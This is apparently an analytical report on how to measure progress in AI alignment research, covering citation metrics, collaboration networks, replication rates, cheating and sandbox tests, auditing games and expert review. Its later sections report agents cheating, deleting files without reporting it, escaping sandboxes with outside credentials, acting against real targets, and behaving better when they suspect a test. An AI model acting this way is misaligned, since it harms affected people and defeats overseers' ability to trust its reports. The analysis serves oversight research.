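| Rewards draw alignment researchers to popular topics | Conjecture |
| Rewards reduce forum theory, replication and negative results | Conjecture |

The researcher who spent 89 hours turning a 20-hour forum post into a paper could have written four more posts in that time, but they would have added nothing to a Google Scholar citation count. Citations also rise as a topic grows, so the safest topic for a researcher who wants them is one that other people are about to work on. Failed replications and other negative results are riskier because they can shrink the literature that would cite them.

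Researchers may still not respond to these incentives. Alignment work could have moved to conferences because more academics joined the field, or because experiments on language models suit the format. For its new residency for experienced researchers, MATS puts the quality of someone's work above formal publications and encourages applications from people whose best work is confidential or unpublished, which is evidence against a simple pull towards citations. Metascientists could test the conjectures by comparing what alignment researchers work on before and after a funder starts asking for citation figures.

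### The case for outside recognition

A pull towards publishing at conferences might even be good for alignment research. People in a small field can come to share mistaken assumptions and judge work by the reputation of its author. Sam Marks complained that alignment researchers often defer to a few senior figures. Conference reviewers from other parts of machine learning have no particular reason to defer to those figures, and may ask for a comparison or an experiment that insiders had not thought necessary.

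Newcomers may gain the most from rewarding citations. Someone without friends in the field can't rely on a senior researcher's recommendation, but can point to a paper that strangers have used. Citations may also become more useful to newcomers as good writing becomes a less reliable sign of quality. Kusumegi and colleagues found that among papers written with a language model, those with more complex prose were less likely to be published, the reverse of the usual pattern. They worry that reviewers will fall back on authors' reputations and institutions. If evaluators also ignored citations, unknown researchers would have even less to show them.

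This is a better argument for seeking outside readers than for counting citations. Newcomers start with no citations and may wait years for them, while famous authors attract more. An insular field can also be highly cited if its members cite each other. An analyst could check for this by adapting the Italian measure to calculate the share of alignment papers' citations that come from within the field. If that share rose along with total citations, much of the apparent growth in recognition would come from within the field. A low share would not necessarily be good news, since the outside citations could come from chemists using an alignment method to design molecules.

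### What the declarations recommend

Journal editors and publishers began the San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA) at a 2012 meeting of cell biologists. Its general recommendation is to stop using journal-based measures to judge individual papers or scientists, particularly the impact factor, which is a journal's average number of citations per article. It also makes 17 specific recommendations, including that funders state their criteria openly and tell applicants, especially those early in their careers, that a paper's content matters more than where it appeared. MATS's figures do not break the general recommendation, because they count citations to papers and do not rank journals. A funder who preferred a conference paper to an equally good forum post would be closer to breaking it.

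The Leiden Manifesto, which five specialists in research evaluation published in *Nature* in 2015, sets out ten principles for using citation counts and other research metrics. It warns that indicators change behaviour, and recommends using several because a single one invites gaming. It also says that numbers should support expert judgement without replacing it, that evaluators should judge individual researchers by reading their work, and that the people under evaluation should be able to check the data. Another principle is that evaluators should assess research against its mission. In alignment, that would mean giving credit for a replication or a forum post if it helped to make AI systems safer, whether or not anyone cited it.

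Baccini and colleagues doubt that these precautions are enough. Italian candidates faced three indicators and seem to have gamed them anyway. But candidates had to pass only two of the three, and self-citation raises both citations and the h-index, so the Italian case does not show that a more varied set of indicators would fail. A funder could consider both citation counts and whether independent teams had reproduced a result, which researchers cannot arrange by citing themselves.

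Their other criticism is harder to answer. Italy did leave the final decision to expert committees, as the manifesto recommends, but the committees considered only candidates who had passed the thresholds. An alignment funder who used citations only to shortlist applicants would give them the same reason to seek citations.

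## What publication data can show about the field

Publication data can also be useful for describing the field without scoring anyone's research. A funder might want to know which topics alignment researchers work on, who works with whom, and how often they check published results. Researchers have less reason to game a description than a ranking, and a description can still be useful despite fairly large errors. If a classifier finds 761 papers on one topic and 2 on another, the second topic is still far smaller even if the classifier missed nine-tenths of its papers.

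### Who works with whom

Roytburg and Miller used conference papers to test whether AI safety has become a separate community from AI ethics, which deals mainly with present harms such as biased systems. After filtering, they had 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors, published at twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025. They scored each paper by the share of its matching keywords that came from their safety list, so a paper with three safety keywords and one ethics keyword scored 0.75. They used these papers to score authors as well, then linked coauthors, keeping only the 4,564 people with at least two papers.

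One study found that 83.1% of collaborations were within either safety or ethics. If people in two groups of similar size chose their co-authors at random, the figure would be about 50%.

Roytburg and Miller chose co-authorship over citations because people who write a paper together have clearly worked together. They argue that citation data are noisy, run in only one direction, and are an imperfect sign of how researchers receive an idea. They accept that co-authorship misses some kinds of influence. A safety researcher may learn a great deal from ethics researchers' papers, but still counts as separate from those researchers unless they write a paper together.

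The 83.1% is probably too high, because collaborating on a paper makes two authors' scores more alike. If two researchers have two papers each and wrote one of them together, that paper supplies half of each person's record, so they will tend to get the same label even if their other papers are in different fields. Roytburg and Miller compared the real network with one whose labels they had shuffled at random, but shuffling removes this effect, so the comparison can't correct for it. A fairer test would label each author using only the papers written without the collaborator in question. By Roytburg and Miller's keywords, 51% of the authors in the network had work in both fields, although a single ambiguous keyword is enough to put someone in that group.

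They left out preprints because preprints have not been peer reviewed, many later appear at conferences and would be counted twice, and the practical way to find all the relevant ones is to follow links between papers or authors, which would bias a study of those links. The network therefore omits some of the newest work and anyone who publishes mostly outside conferences. Including preprints could raise or lower the share of collaborations that fall within one field. Suppose the conference data contain 1,000 collaborations, 831 of them within one field, and another 500 appear only in preprints. The overall share would fall to 75% if 60% of the preprint collaborations were within one field, and rise to 87% if 95% were.

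### Dependence on a few people

A field that relies on a few people to connect its parts could suffer if they left. To measure this reliance, Roytburg and Miller found the shortest chains of co-authors linking safety researchers to ethics researchers and counted how many passed through the researchers with the most collaborators. In the abstract, they write that 5% of papers account for over 85% of the connections, but in the results they give this figure for 5% of authors.

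| Network | Chains through the top 1% of authors | Chains through the top 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Real network | 58.0% | 88.1% |
| Same collaborations, field labels shuffled | 52.9% | 86.4% |
| Same number of collaborators each, partners random | 38.3% | 77.0% |

The chains are concentrated in a few people, but very little of that concentration concerns the divide between safety and ethics. With random labels, the top 5% still carry 86.4% of the chains, because in any network a few people with many collaborators lie on most of the short routes. Removing the 100 best-connected authors necessarily eliminates every chain through the top 1%, because the top 1% is only about 46 people and all of them are among the 100. This result therefore doesn't support Roytburg and Miller's claim that the connections are fragile.

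The distances between safety and ethics researchers are also smaller than Roytburg and Miller's word "schism" suggests. Chains of up to five links connect 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the labels are random, so there is some separation. But such chains connect only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers. By this measure, ethics researchers are slightly closer to safety researchers than to each other.

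### Topics and habits

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared their 1,780 safety papers with 1,770 papers from two AI ethics conferences. They used software to group papers with similar titles and abstracts, then labelled the risks and remedies by hand. Ethics researchers had concentrated on injustice and tangible harms, and safety researchers on anticipating risks from more capable systems, but both groups were concerned with transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. This is compatible with Roytburg and Miller's result, since people who rarely write together can still work on the same problems. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's safety list includes preprints and papers from lab websites, but no blog posts, because posts usually lack the necessary metadata.

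Topic counts can also show how concentrated a field is. In Silva and Oduro's 2,182 safety papers, three topics account for 72%:

- interpretability, with 761 papers
- red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses, with 422
- alignment training, with 398

Control, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, and biological risks together have 28 papers. Control has only two, much as in the public conference tracker. Silva and Oduro go too far in concluding that the catastrophic risks behind the field's public case are almost absent from its peer-reviewed research. Like the tracker, they gave each paper one topic and left out workshops and preprints. A paper on interpretability may also address the same risks, and people who study biological risks may publish in biology journals or withhold results they consider too dangerous. But the gap between 761 papers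 and 2 is large enough that a funder would be right to ask who is working on control.

The same data show how safety researchers work. About 94% of the papers rely on automated metrics, while 1.1% include a study of people, 0.8% draw on deployed systems and 0.4% audit a system. These figures cover only what authors mention in their abstracts, but a practice that half the field followed would be unlikely to appear in so few of them.

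### How often researchers check results

In a pilot study, Navaie read ten alignment papers and recorded whether each followed certain research practices. Four were about reinforcement learning from human feedback, three about red-teaming or safety evaluation, two about interpretability and one about robustness. None cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study of its central claim. Nine discussed remaining risks, although a substantive limitations section was enough to count.

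Navaie gives a 95% confidence interval of 0–27.8% for the share of alignment papers that cite independent verification. He uses the Wilson interval, which contains every true rate p that is close enough to the observed rate:

|observed rate − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For zero papers out of ten, the upper limit is 1.96²/(10 + 1.96²), or 27.8%. If one alignment paper in five cited independent verification, a random sample of ten would include no such papers about 11% of the time, so the pilot's result doesn't rule out a rate that high. For the nine papers that discussed remaining risks, the interval is 59.6–98.2%.

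The interval accounts only for sampling error and assumes that the ten papers are a random sample and that Navaie coded them correctly. He was the only coder, and he is proposing a code of conduct that would require independent verification, so he had a reason to expect this result. If he overlooked a single citation, the result would be one out of ten, with an interval of 1.8–40.4%. A larger sample doesn't remove coding errors. Silva and Oduro found that none of the 2,182 safety papers they studied named Black or African-diaspora communities, which gives an upper limit of 0.18%, but they warn that their intervals ignore classification errors. When they checked disagreements between two models, they found four papers in their wider collection that named these communities and that their main model had missed.

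Navaie describes the ten papers as indicative and is preparing a study of at least 30 papers with two coders. If none of 30 cited independent verification, the upper limit would fall to about 11%. Separately, he scored eight well-known papers from 0 to 2 on eight principles. He reports that independent verification scored near zero in every group, but his table gives averages of 0.75 for human feedback and 1 for both interpretability and robustness. A score of 1 means the original team ran strong checks but there was no independent one, so these averages are consistent with his main complaint.

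Even a perfect version of the pilot would not measure how often researchers replicate alignment results. A paper can cite only checks done before it was finished, and most replications come later. Navaie's figure would still be zero even if other teams had successfully replicated all ten central claims the following year.

To measure replication, an analyst would have to go through the papers that cite each result and record who tried to replicate the central claim, on which models, and what happened. Citation data is useful for this because anyone who repeats an experiment will almost certainly cite the original.

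The number of replication attempts and the share that succeed can move in opposite directions. Suppose researchers try to replicate 10 of one year's 100 papers and succeed with 8. A few years later, they try to replicate 60 of that year's 100 papers and succeed with 36. The success rate has fallen from 80% to 60%, but the number of confirmed results has risen from 8 to 36.

Attempts to reproduce published research could have low success rates. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce 18 published studies centred on language models. None of the studies that could be run reproduced fully. AI may also make such attempts much cheaper. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026), Falck, Sabri and colleagues trained an AI agent to recreate figures from well-known papers. The agent had an hour for each figure and a seventh of a graphics chip,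 and could not see the original. An AI judge preferred its work to that of two leading general-purpose models on 73% of the machine learning tasks.

If agents like this become common, the number of replications could rise sharply without alignment researchers becoming any more careful. A failed replication does not show that the original was wrong, because Falck and colleagues point out that papers leave out details, and their agent often had to run a smaller version of the experiment. A successful replication can also be weak evidence, because alignment researchers often need to show that a model will not do something, and repeating the original tests provides less evidence about that than trying new ones.

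### From description to progress

Each of these patterns needs a further assumption before it says anything about progress.

| Pattern in the data | What else would have to be true |
|---|---|
| Most papers are on a few topics | Solving alignment depends more on other topics, or on these ones |
| A few authors connect the field | Useful ideas spread mainly through co-authors, and nobody would replace these people |
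| A topic has hardly any papers | The topic matters, and nobody is studying it where the data don't reach |
| Researchers replicate more results | They are checking claims that matter for safety, and not just the easiest ones |

Toner and Acharya suggested in 2022 that the prestige of adversarial examples may have led researchers to neglect related problems. Publication data can support part of this claim by showing how many papers address each problem. But whether any neglect slowed progress depends on what researchers would have discovered if they had worked on the other problems instead.

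Some of these assumptions can be tested. Navaie proposes comparing papers that follow his principles with similar papers that don't, to see whether the first group's results replicate more often and whether its authors correct more errors. Until someone does this, a rise in good research habits is a reason for optimism about alignment, but it can't be used to measure progress.

Interpretability is a useful example because it is the largest topic. Suppose the number of interpretability papers triples from 100 a year to 300. The methods may have started to work, so more people want to use and extend them. The topic may instead have become fashionable, or easier to publish on because researchers can download models and ready-made tools and get a result in weeks. Toner and Acharya thought that a European privacy law could also have encouraged interpretability research in Europe, because it might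 have given people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. Success could even reduce the number of papers, if it settled the main questions and researchers moved on.

More detailed data could help separate these explanations. If interpretability methods were working well, people studying other safety problems should be using them. Silva and Oduro found that 37.6% of safety papers, or about 820, analyse the inside of a model. If nearly all 761 interpretability papers do so, as one would expect, then only about 60 of the other 1,421 do. This suggests that up to 2025 interpretability researchers mostly supplied methods to each other, though the estimate is rough and based on abstracts. If the 60 became 600, that would be good evidence that other researchers had found the methods useful. They could still be wrong about that, so the methods would need to be tested on models with known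 flaws.

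## Measuring progress by model behaviour and expert judgement

Alignment researchers want to change how AI systems behave, and anyone with access to a system can observe its behaviour without waiting for citations. Researchers can give a model tasks and record what it does, or hide a flaw in it and see whether auditors find the flaw. They can also ask experts to judge progress, because experts can consider evidence that no test covers.

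### Cheating rates and sandbox tests

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety, launched a public record of its results on 1 December 2026. One of its tests measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* defines the cheating rate as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that was asked to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

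The cheating rates range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, so rates can differ almost eightfold between models from the same company. Rates can also vary widely between scenarios, which an average doesn't show. A model could score 0.8% by cheating in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the other 24. A company that used it mainly for that kind of task would see it cheat much more often than 0.8% of the time.

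Anthropic tests whether its models stay inside a sandbox, an environment meant to confine them. Pogorelec (2026) covers the latest results in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. In a deliberately weakened sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 used outside files or credentials in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5.

Tests of model behaviour are fast. Gray Swan had a score for GPT-6.2 Astra within two weeks of its release, whereas most citation measures take years. The tests also measure something much closer to alignment than citations do. But a fall in cheating doesn't show that researchers have found a general solution, since a company can train a model to avoid the kinds of cheating that the tests look for.

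Changing the instructions alone can greatly affect how often models cheat. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models a set of hacking challenges and told them, with increasing strictness, not to cheat. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% without any retraining. Some of the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the computers that ran the test, and four models cheated more under some of the stricter instructions. A company could therefore lower its models' cheating rate by rewriting a prompt, so an analyst comparing two years would have to keep the instructions the same.

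Agents' scores when working alone may not predict how they behave in teams. Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents for *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate cheat and get the work accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

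Testers also have to recognise cheating when it happens. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) notes that they usually rely on people or language models to spot it, and that both can be unreliable. Efroni instead plants loopholes in the tasks, so that software can detect when an agent uses one. This should make scores easier to compare over time, though the software will miss cheating through any other loophole.

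### Models that suspect a test

A model that recognises a test might behave better than it would elsewhere. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness, and it is becoming common. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

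A hypothetical calculation shows why this matters. Suppose Mythos 5.2 would break out of its sandbox 39% of the time when it didn't suspect a test, exactly like Mythos 5, but only 2% of the time when it did. If it suspected a test in 96% of cases, testers would observe a rate of:

0.96 × 2% + 0.04 × 39% ≈ 3.5%

Anthropic observed 3.1%. A model that had only got better at recognising tests could therefore score almost as well as one that had really improved. This is a possibility, not an estimate, because the 96% comes from a different set of tests, and a model can consider that it might be in a test without acting differently.

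Anthropic uses interpretability tools to look for signs that a model is internally treating a situation as a test and letting this shape a substantive choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that Anthropic found such signs in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, and in 32–36% for three earlier models. One of these, Opus 5.5 (36%), had almost the same sandbox rate as Mythos 5.2 (3.3%), so the extra awareness of being tested seems to have made little difference. But cheema mainly complains that Anthropic barely estimates how, or how much, awareness changes behaviour. Testers could run each scenario twice, once with obvious signs of a test and once with as few as possible, and publish both rates.

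Even experts with full access to the results can disagree about whether better model behaviour shows progress in alignment. In July 2026, AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with access to the real internet. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Newer models behaved better when Anthropic and AISI investigated, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations disagree about whether better training or evaluation awareness explains the improvement.

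Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, if asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model says it thinks the situation is simulated. Good behaviour is less reliable evidence, so a high cheating rate is stronger evidence of misalignment than a low one is of alignment.

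One way to avoid this problem is to count failures in real use. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an AI agent deliberately acted against its user's intention, and scores each for overreach and deception; 25 involve both. These cases are good evidence of what can happen, but their number depends on how many people use agents and how much companies disclose. Agents that hide their actions well are also the least likely to appear on the list.

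Total harm can rise even if models really do behave better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes the model as the company's best-aligned so far on every dimension it could measure, but also as the one that poses the greatest alignment risk. Anthropic compares it to a skilled mountain guide, whose clients choose more dangerous climbs. A fall in the rate of sandbox-breaking from 39% to 3.1% would be progress in alignment, but it might not make anyone safer. If agents also took on 20 times as many comparable tasks, the number of breaches would rise by about 60%.

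### Benchmarks that follow capability

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues tested whether safety benchmarks measure anything different from general capability. They collected dozens of language models' scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. They then combined each model's scores into a single capability score, weighting the tests to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. Finally, they calculated how closely each safety benchmark correlated with that score.

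The correlation between test scores and model capability was about 0.8 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and for ETHICS, which tests whether they can predict ordinary moral judgements. Scores on tests of social bias were much less closely correlated with capability. More capable models did worse on a test of dangerous knowledge because they knew more of it.

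A correlation of 0.8 means that a benchmark shares about 64% of its variation with capability (0.8²). If the best score on such a benchmark rises from 60 to 80 in a year, and the new model's capability alone would predict a score of 77, only 3 of the 20 points need another explanation. The other 17 may still be a real benefit, since a model that knows more repeats fewer misconceptions. But they would probably have come without any alignment research, so they don't measure its progress.

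Cheating might be a better measure by this standard. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports AISI's results from 475 runs per model, including cheating rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4 and 9.1% for Claude 4.7 Opus. According to CyberScoop, AISI found that a model's tendency to cheat was unrelated to its capability, and AISI researchers suspect that training methods are responsible.

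Gray Swan's results are less reassuring. The seven lowest cheating rates all belong to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which also make some of the most capable models. Those companies may be better at alignment, or capable models may have less need to cheat on these tasks. Comparing equally capable models from different companies would help separate the two explanations.

Cheating can also raise capability scores, and Ren and colleagues' method can't correct for this. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. In Kouremetis's tests, models passed an average of 41.5% of the challenges under the original instructions, but only 26.1% without cheating. If a company stopped its model from cheating, the model could appear to have become less capable, and a comparison of safety with capability would be wrong about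 both.

### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team trains a flaw into a model and another team tries to find it without being told what it is. The auditors might question the model, search its training data or examine its inner workings. In the best-developed game, the model's hidden goal is to give whatever answers automated graders would rate highly. The model can describe this goal but normally doesn't.

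In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, Sam Marks proposes scoring a tool by how much it changes an AI agent's success rate at auditing games. The agent plays many times with the tool and many times without it. People can't do this because they know the answer after playing a game once, whereas an agent can start afresh every time. When Anthropic tried this metric in 2025, interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data helped most. Marks thought this might be the strongest evidence yet that interpretability was becoming useful for alignment, which a count of interpretability papers can't show.

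Automation makes small improvements measurable. If an agent finds the flaw in 50% of runs without a tool and 60% with it, the margin of error on the difference is about 19 percentage points with 50 runs of each kind and about 7 with 400. More runs on one test model don't show how the tool would do on another, so the field also needs many test models.

Test models take a lot of work to build. Marks estimates that the first good one took 8–12 person-months, about 30% of which probably went into developing a training technique. He guesses that he could make another of similar quality in 1.5–3 person-months. At that rate, a set of 20 would take 30–60 person-months, which a large company could easily staff but most university groups could not.

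Fabien Roger agrees that building good test models is the hard part, but doubts that automated auditors add much. He expects most tools to succeed almost always or almost never on a given model, so he cares less about raising an agent's success rate from 50% to 60% than about whether a tool "obviously helps a ton". He also expects a tool's success to vary greatly between test models, in which case its average score will depend largely on which ones people happened to build. Marks puts more weight on small improvements, and argues that researchers need a test they can repeat during a project to see whether the work is going well.

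Ryan Greenblatt raises a more serious objection. Today's models are bad at keeping secrets, so auditors can often expose a flaw by testing behaviour alone, but Greenblatt doesn't expect this to work on the systems that worry him most. Researchers could spend years improving tools that find flaws in today's models, and the tools might still fail on a model that was good at hiding its goals. He also points out that a tool might help an AI agent only by making up for the agent's limitations, in which case it would be less useful to people.

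The measure is also open to a form of safetywashing, because gains from a more capable agent can be mistaken for gains from better tools. Suppose last year's agent found 20% of the hidden flaws, and this year's finds 60% with the same tools and 75% with a new one. Of the 55-point improvement, 40 points come from the more capable agent and 15 from the new tool. A fair comparison of tools has to use the same agent for each, although a company that wants to find flaws will care about the total improvement.

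Marks also notes that his team had to tune its agents on the same test model that it used to score them, and that someone who knows the answer can accidentally steer an agent towards it. He adds that tools might work only on artificial flaws. He suggests checking this by testing agents on released models whose flaws came to light later, such as a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew for flattering users. That would be more realistic, but nobody can be sure that users have found all the flaws in a released model.

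### Forum votes and reviews

Forum votes cover much of the work that citation databases miss. LessWrong, the discussion site that also carries Alignment Forum posts, holds an annual review of older posts. Users nominate posts, cast preliminary votes, write reviews and then vote again. *Review AI Alignment posts* asked alignment researchers to assess work from 2021 through this process. Users had nominated 88 posts from that year. The organiser thought the field needed more review, but hesitated to create anything official because researchers still lacked shared standards of quality.

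One commenter often found alignment posts confused or badly argued, but doubted that reviews would help. They thought reviewers would have to reason better than the authors to fix these problems, and that most reviews would probably repeat old disagreements about whether the work was worth doing. Another commenter replied that reviewers only have to make different mistakes from the authors. This is right in principle, because if an author and a reviewer each independently miss half of all errors, only a quarter get past both. The first commenter agreed but still didn't expect reviewers to catch much, because forum users rarely engage with technical details and often don't know enough about machine learning to judge them.

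The same commenter said that alignment researchers often accept a paper's technical claims but disagree sharply about whether it makes progress on alignment. This makes it harder to get a single score from experts. The commenter had spent about six months in total debating such disagreements and thought the main obstacle was finding productive ways to argue about them.

A better review would therefore ask separately whether the result is correct and whether it matters. Another participant in the debate proposed almost exactly this, and suggested that the field needed more criticism of whether results are correct. The two questions may also be best asked at different times. Technical errors are most useful to find soon after publication, while a result's importance may be clearer after two years, though by then hindsight can distort reviewers' memory of what seemed promising.

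Votes also only rank posts against each other, so they can't show whether 2021 was a good year for alignment. Voters know who wrote each post and how popular it already is, so their votes may partly repeat the judgement readers made when the post appeared.

### Panels, surveys and forecasts

Averaging several experts' ratings reduces the effect of individual opinion. If any two experts' ratings correlate at r, the average from a panel of k experts should correlate with the average from another such panel at:

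kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Nobody seems to have measured r, the correlation between two experts' ratings, for alignment research. One estimate for the novelty of research ideas is about 0.37. At that level, the average ratings of two three-person panels would correlate at 0.64, and those of two ten-person panels at 0.85. But a larger panel doesn't remove errors that its members share. If all ten experts assume that today's methods will work on more capable models, their ratings will agree closely but may all be wrong.

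An annual survey could measure how much progress working alignment researchers think the field has made, but its results would depend on who was still in the field. If many optimists gave up their safety jobs, as Adrià Garriga-Alonso did, the average answer would become more pessimistic even if nobody changed their mind. Surveying the same people each year, including those who leave, would avoid this.

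Forecasts can miss progress because good forecasters already allow for the progress they expect. Suppose they give a 40% chance that researchers will solve alignment in time. If the next year's research goes about as well as they expected, they will still say 40%, even if the researchers achieved a lot. The forecast will rise if research goes better than expected, but also if AI development slows down.

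Forecasts of specific results are more informative because someone can check them. For example, researchers could predict how often a new model will cheat in certain situations and then run the tests. One common penalty, the Brier score, is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A researcher who gives an 80% chance to something that happens gets 0.04, and one who gives it 30% gets 0.49. If researchers' average penalty fell from year to year on equally difficult questions, their understanding of models would probably be improving, which is progress on Finnur Dellsén's account.

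AI companies also publish their own staff's judgements of risk. In its documentation for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. It kept the rating at "low" for Mythos 5.2, despite the much better sandbox results. That seems reasonable, since Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more widespread than the company believes. Staff can allow for that possibility when they rate the risk, but it isn't reflected in a cheating rate.

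Such judgements are hard for outsiders to check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees with the "low" rating but argues that Anthropic's risk decisions are ultimately "a function of vibes". He wants Anthropic to explain, for example, what score in biology would have put the model in a higher risk category. Without a threshold set in advance, a company can decide that the latest rise was too small to matter, and it has a commercial interest in doing so.

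### Comparing the measures

Tests of models show whether behaviour has changed, but not which research changed it. Citations can help trace a method from a paper to its users, though they don't show whether the method worked. The ratings below are rough and assume that people apply each measure carefully.

| Measure | Coverage | Speed | Resistance to gaming | Closeness to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
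| Citation counts | Most papers, few forum posts | Years | Low | Low; they measure attention |
| Disruption index | Papers with well-recorded references | Five years or more | Low | Low; it measures how later authors cite |
| Novelty scores | Papers with usable text or references | Usually days | Low | Low; good work can be unoriginal |
| Behavioural tests | Behaviours that someone thought to test | Days or weeks | Moderate if the tests stay private | High if models behave the same elsewhere |
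| Public safety benchmarks | Many models, narrow questions | Days | Low | Low if scores follow capability |
| Auditing games | A few test models | Days, after months of preparation | Moderate | High for finding flaws, low for fixing them |
| Incident lists | Incidents that become public | Weeks or months | Moderate; companies can withhold cases | High, but counts depend on use |
| Forum votes and reviews | Forum posts, few papers | A year or more for annual reviews | Low | Moderate; they mix quality with popularity |
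| Surveys and forecasts | The whole field | Weeks | Moderate | Moderate; experts may share mistakes |
| Structured expert review | A sample of papers and posts | Months | Fairly high if judges are independent | Fairly high for today's models, uncertain for later ones |
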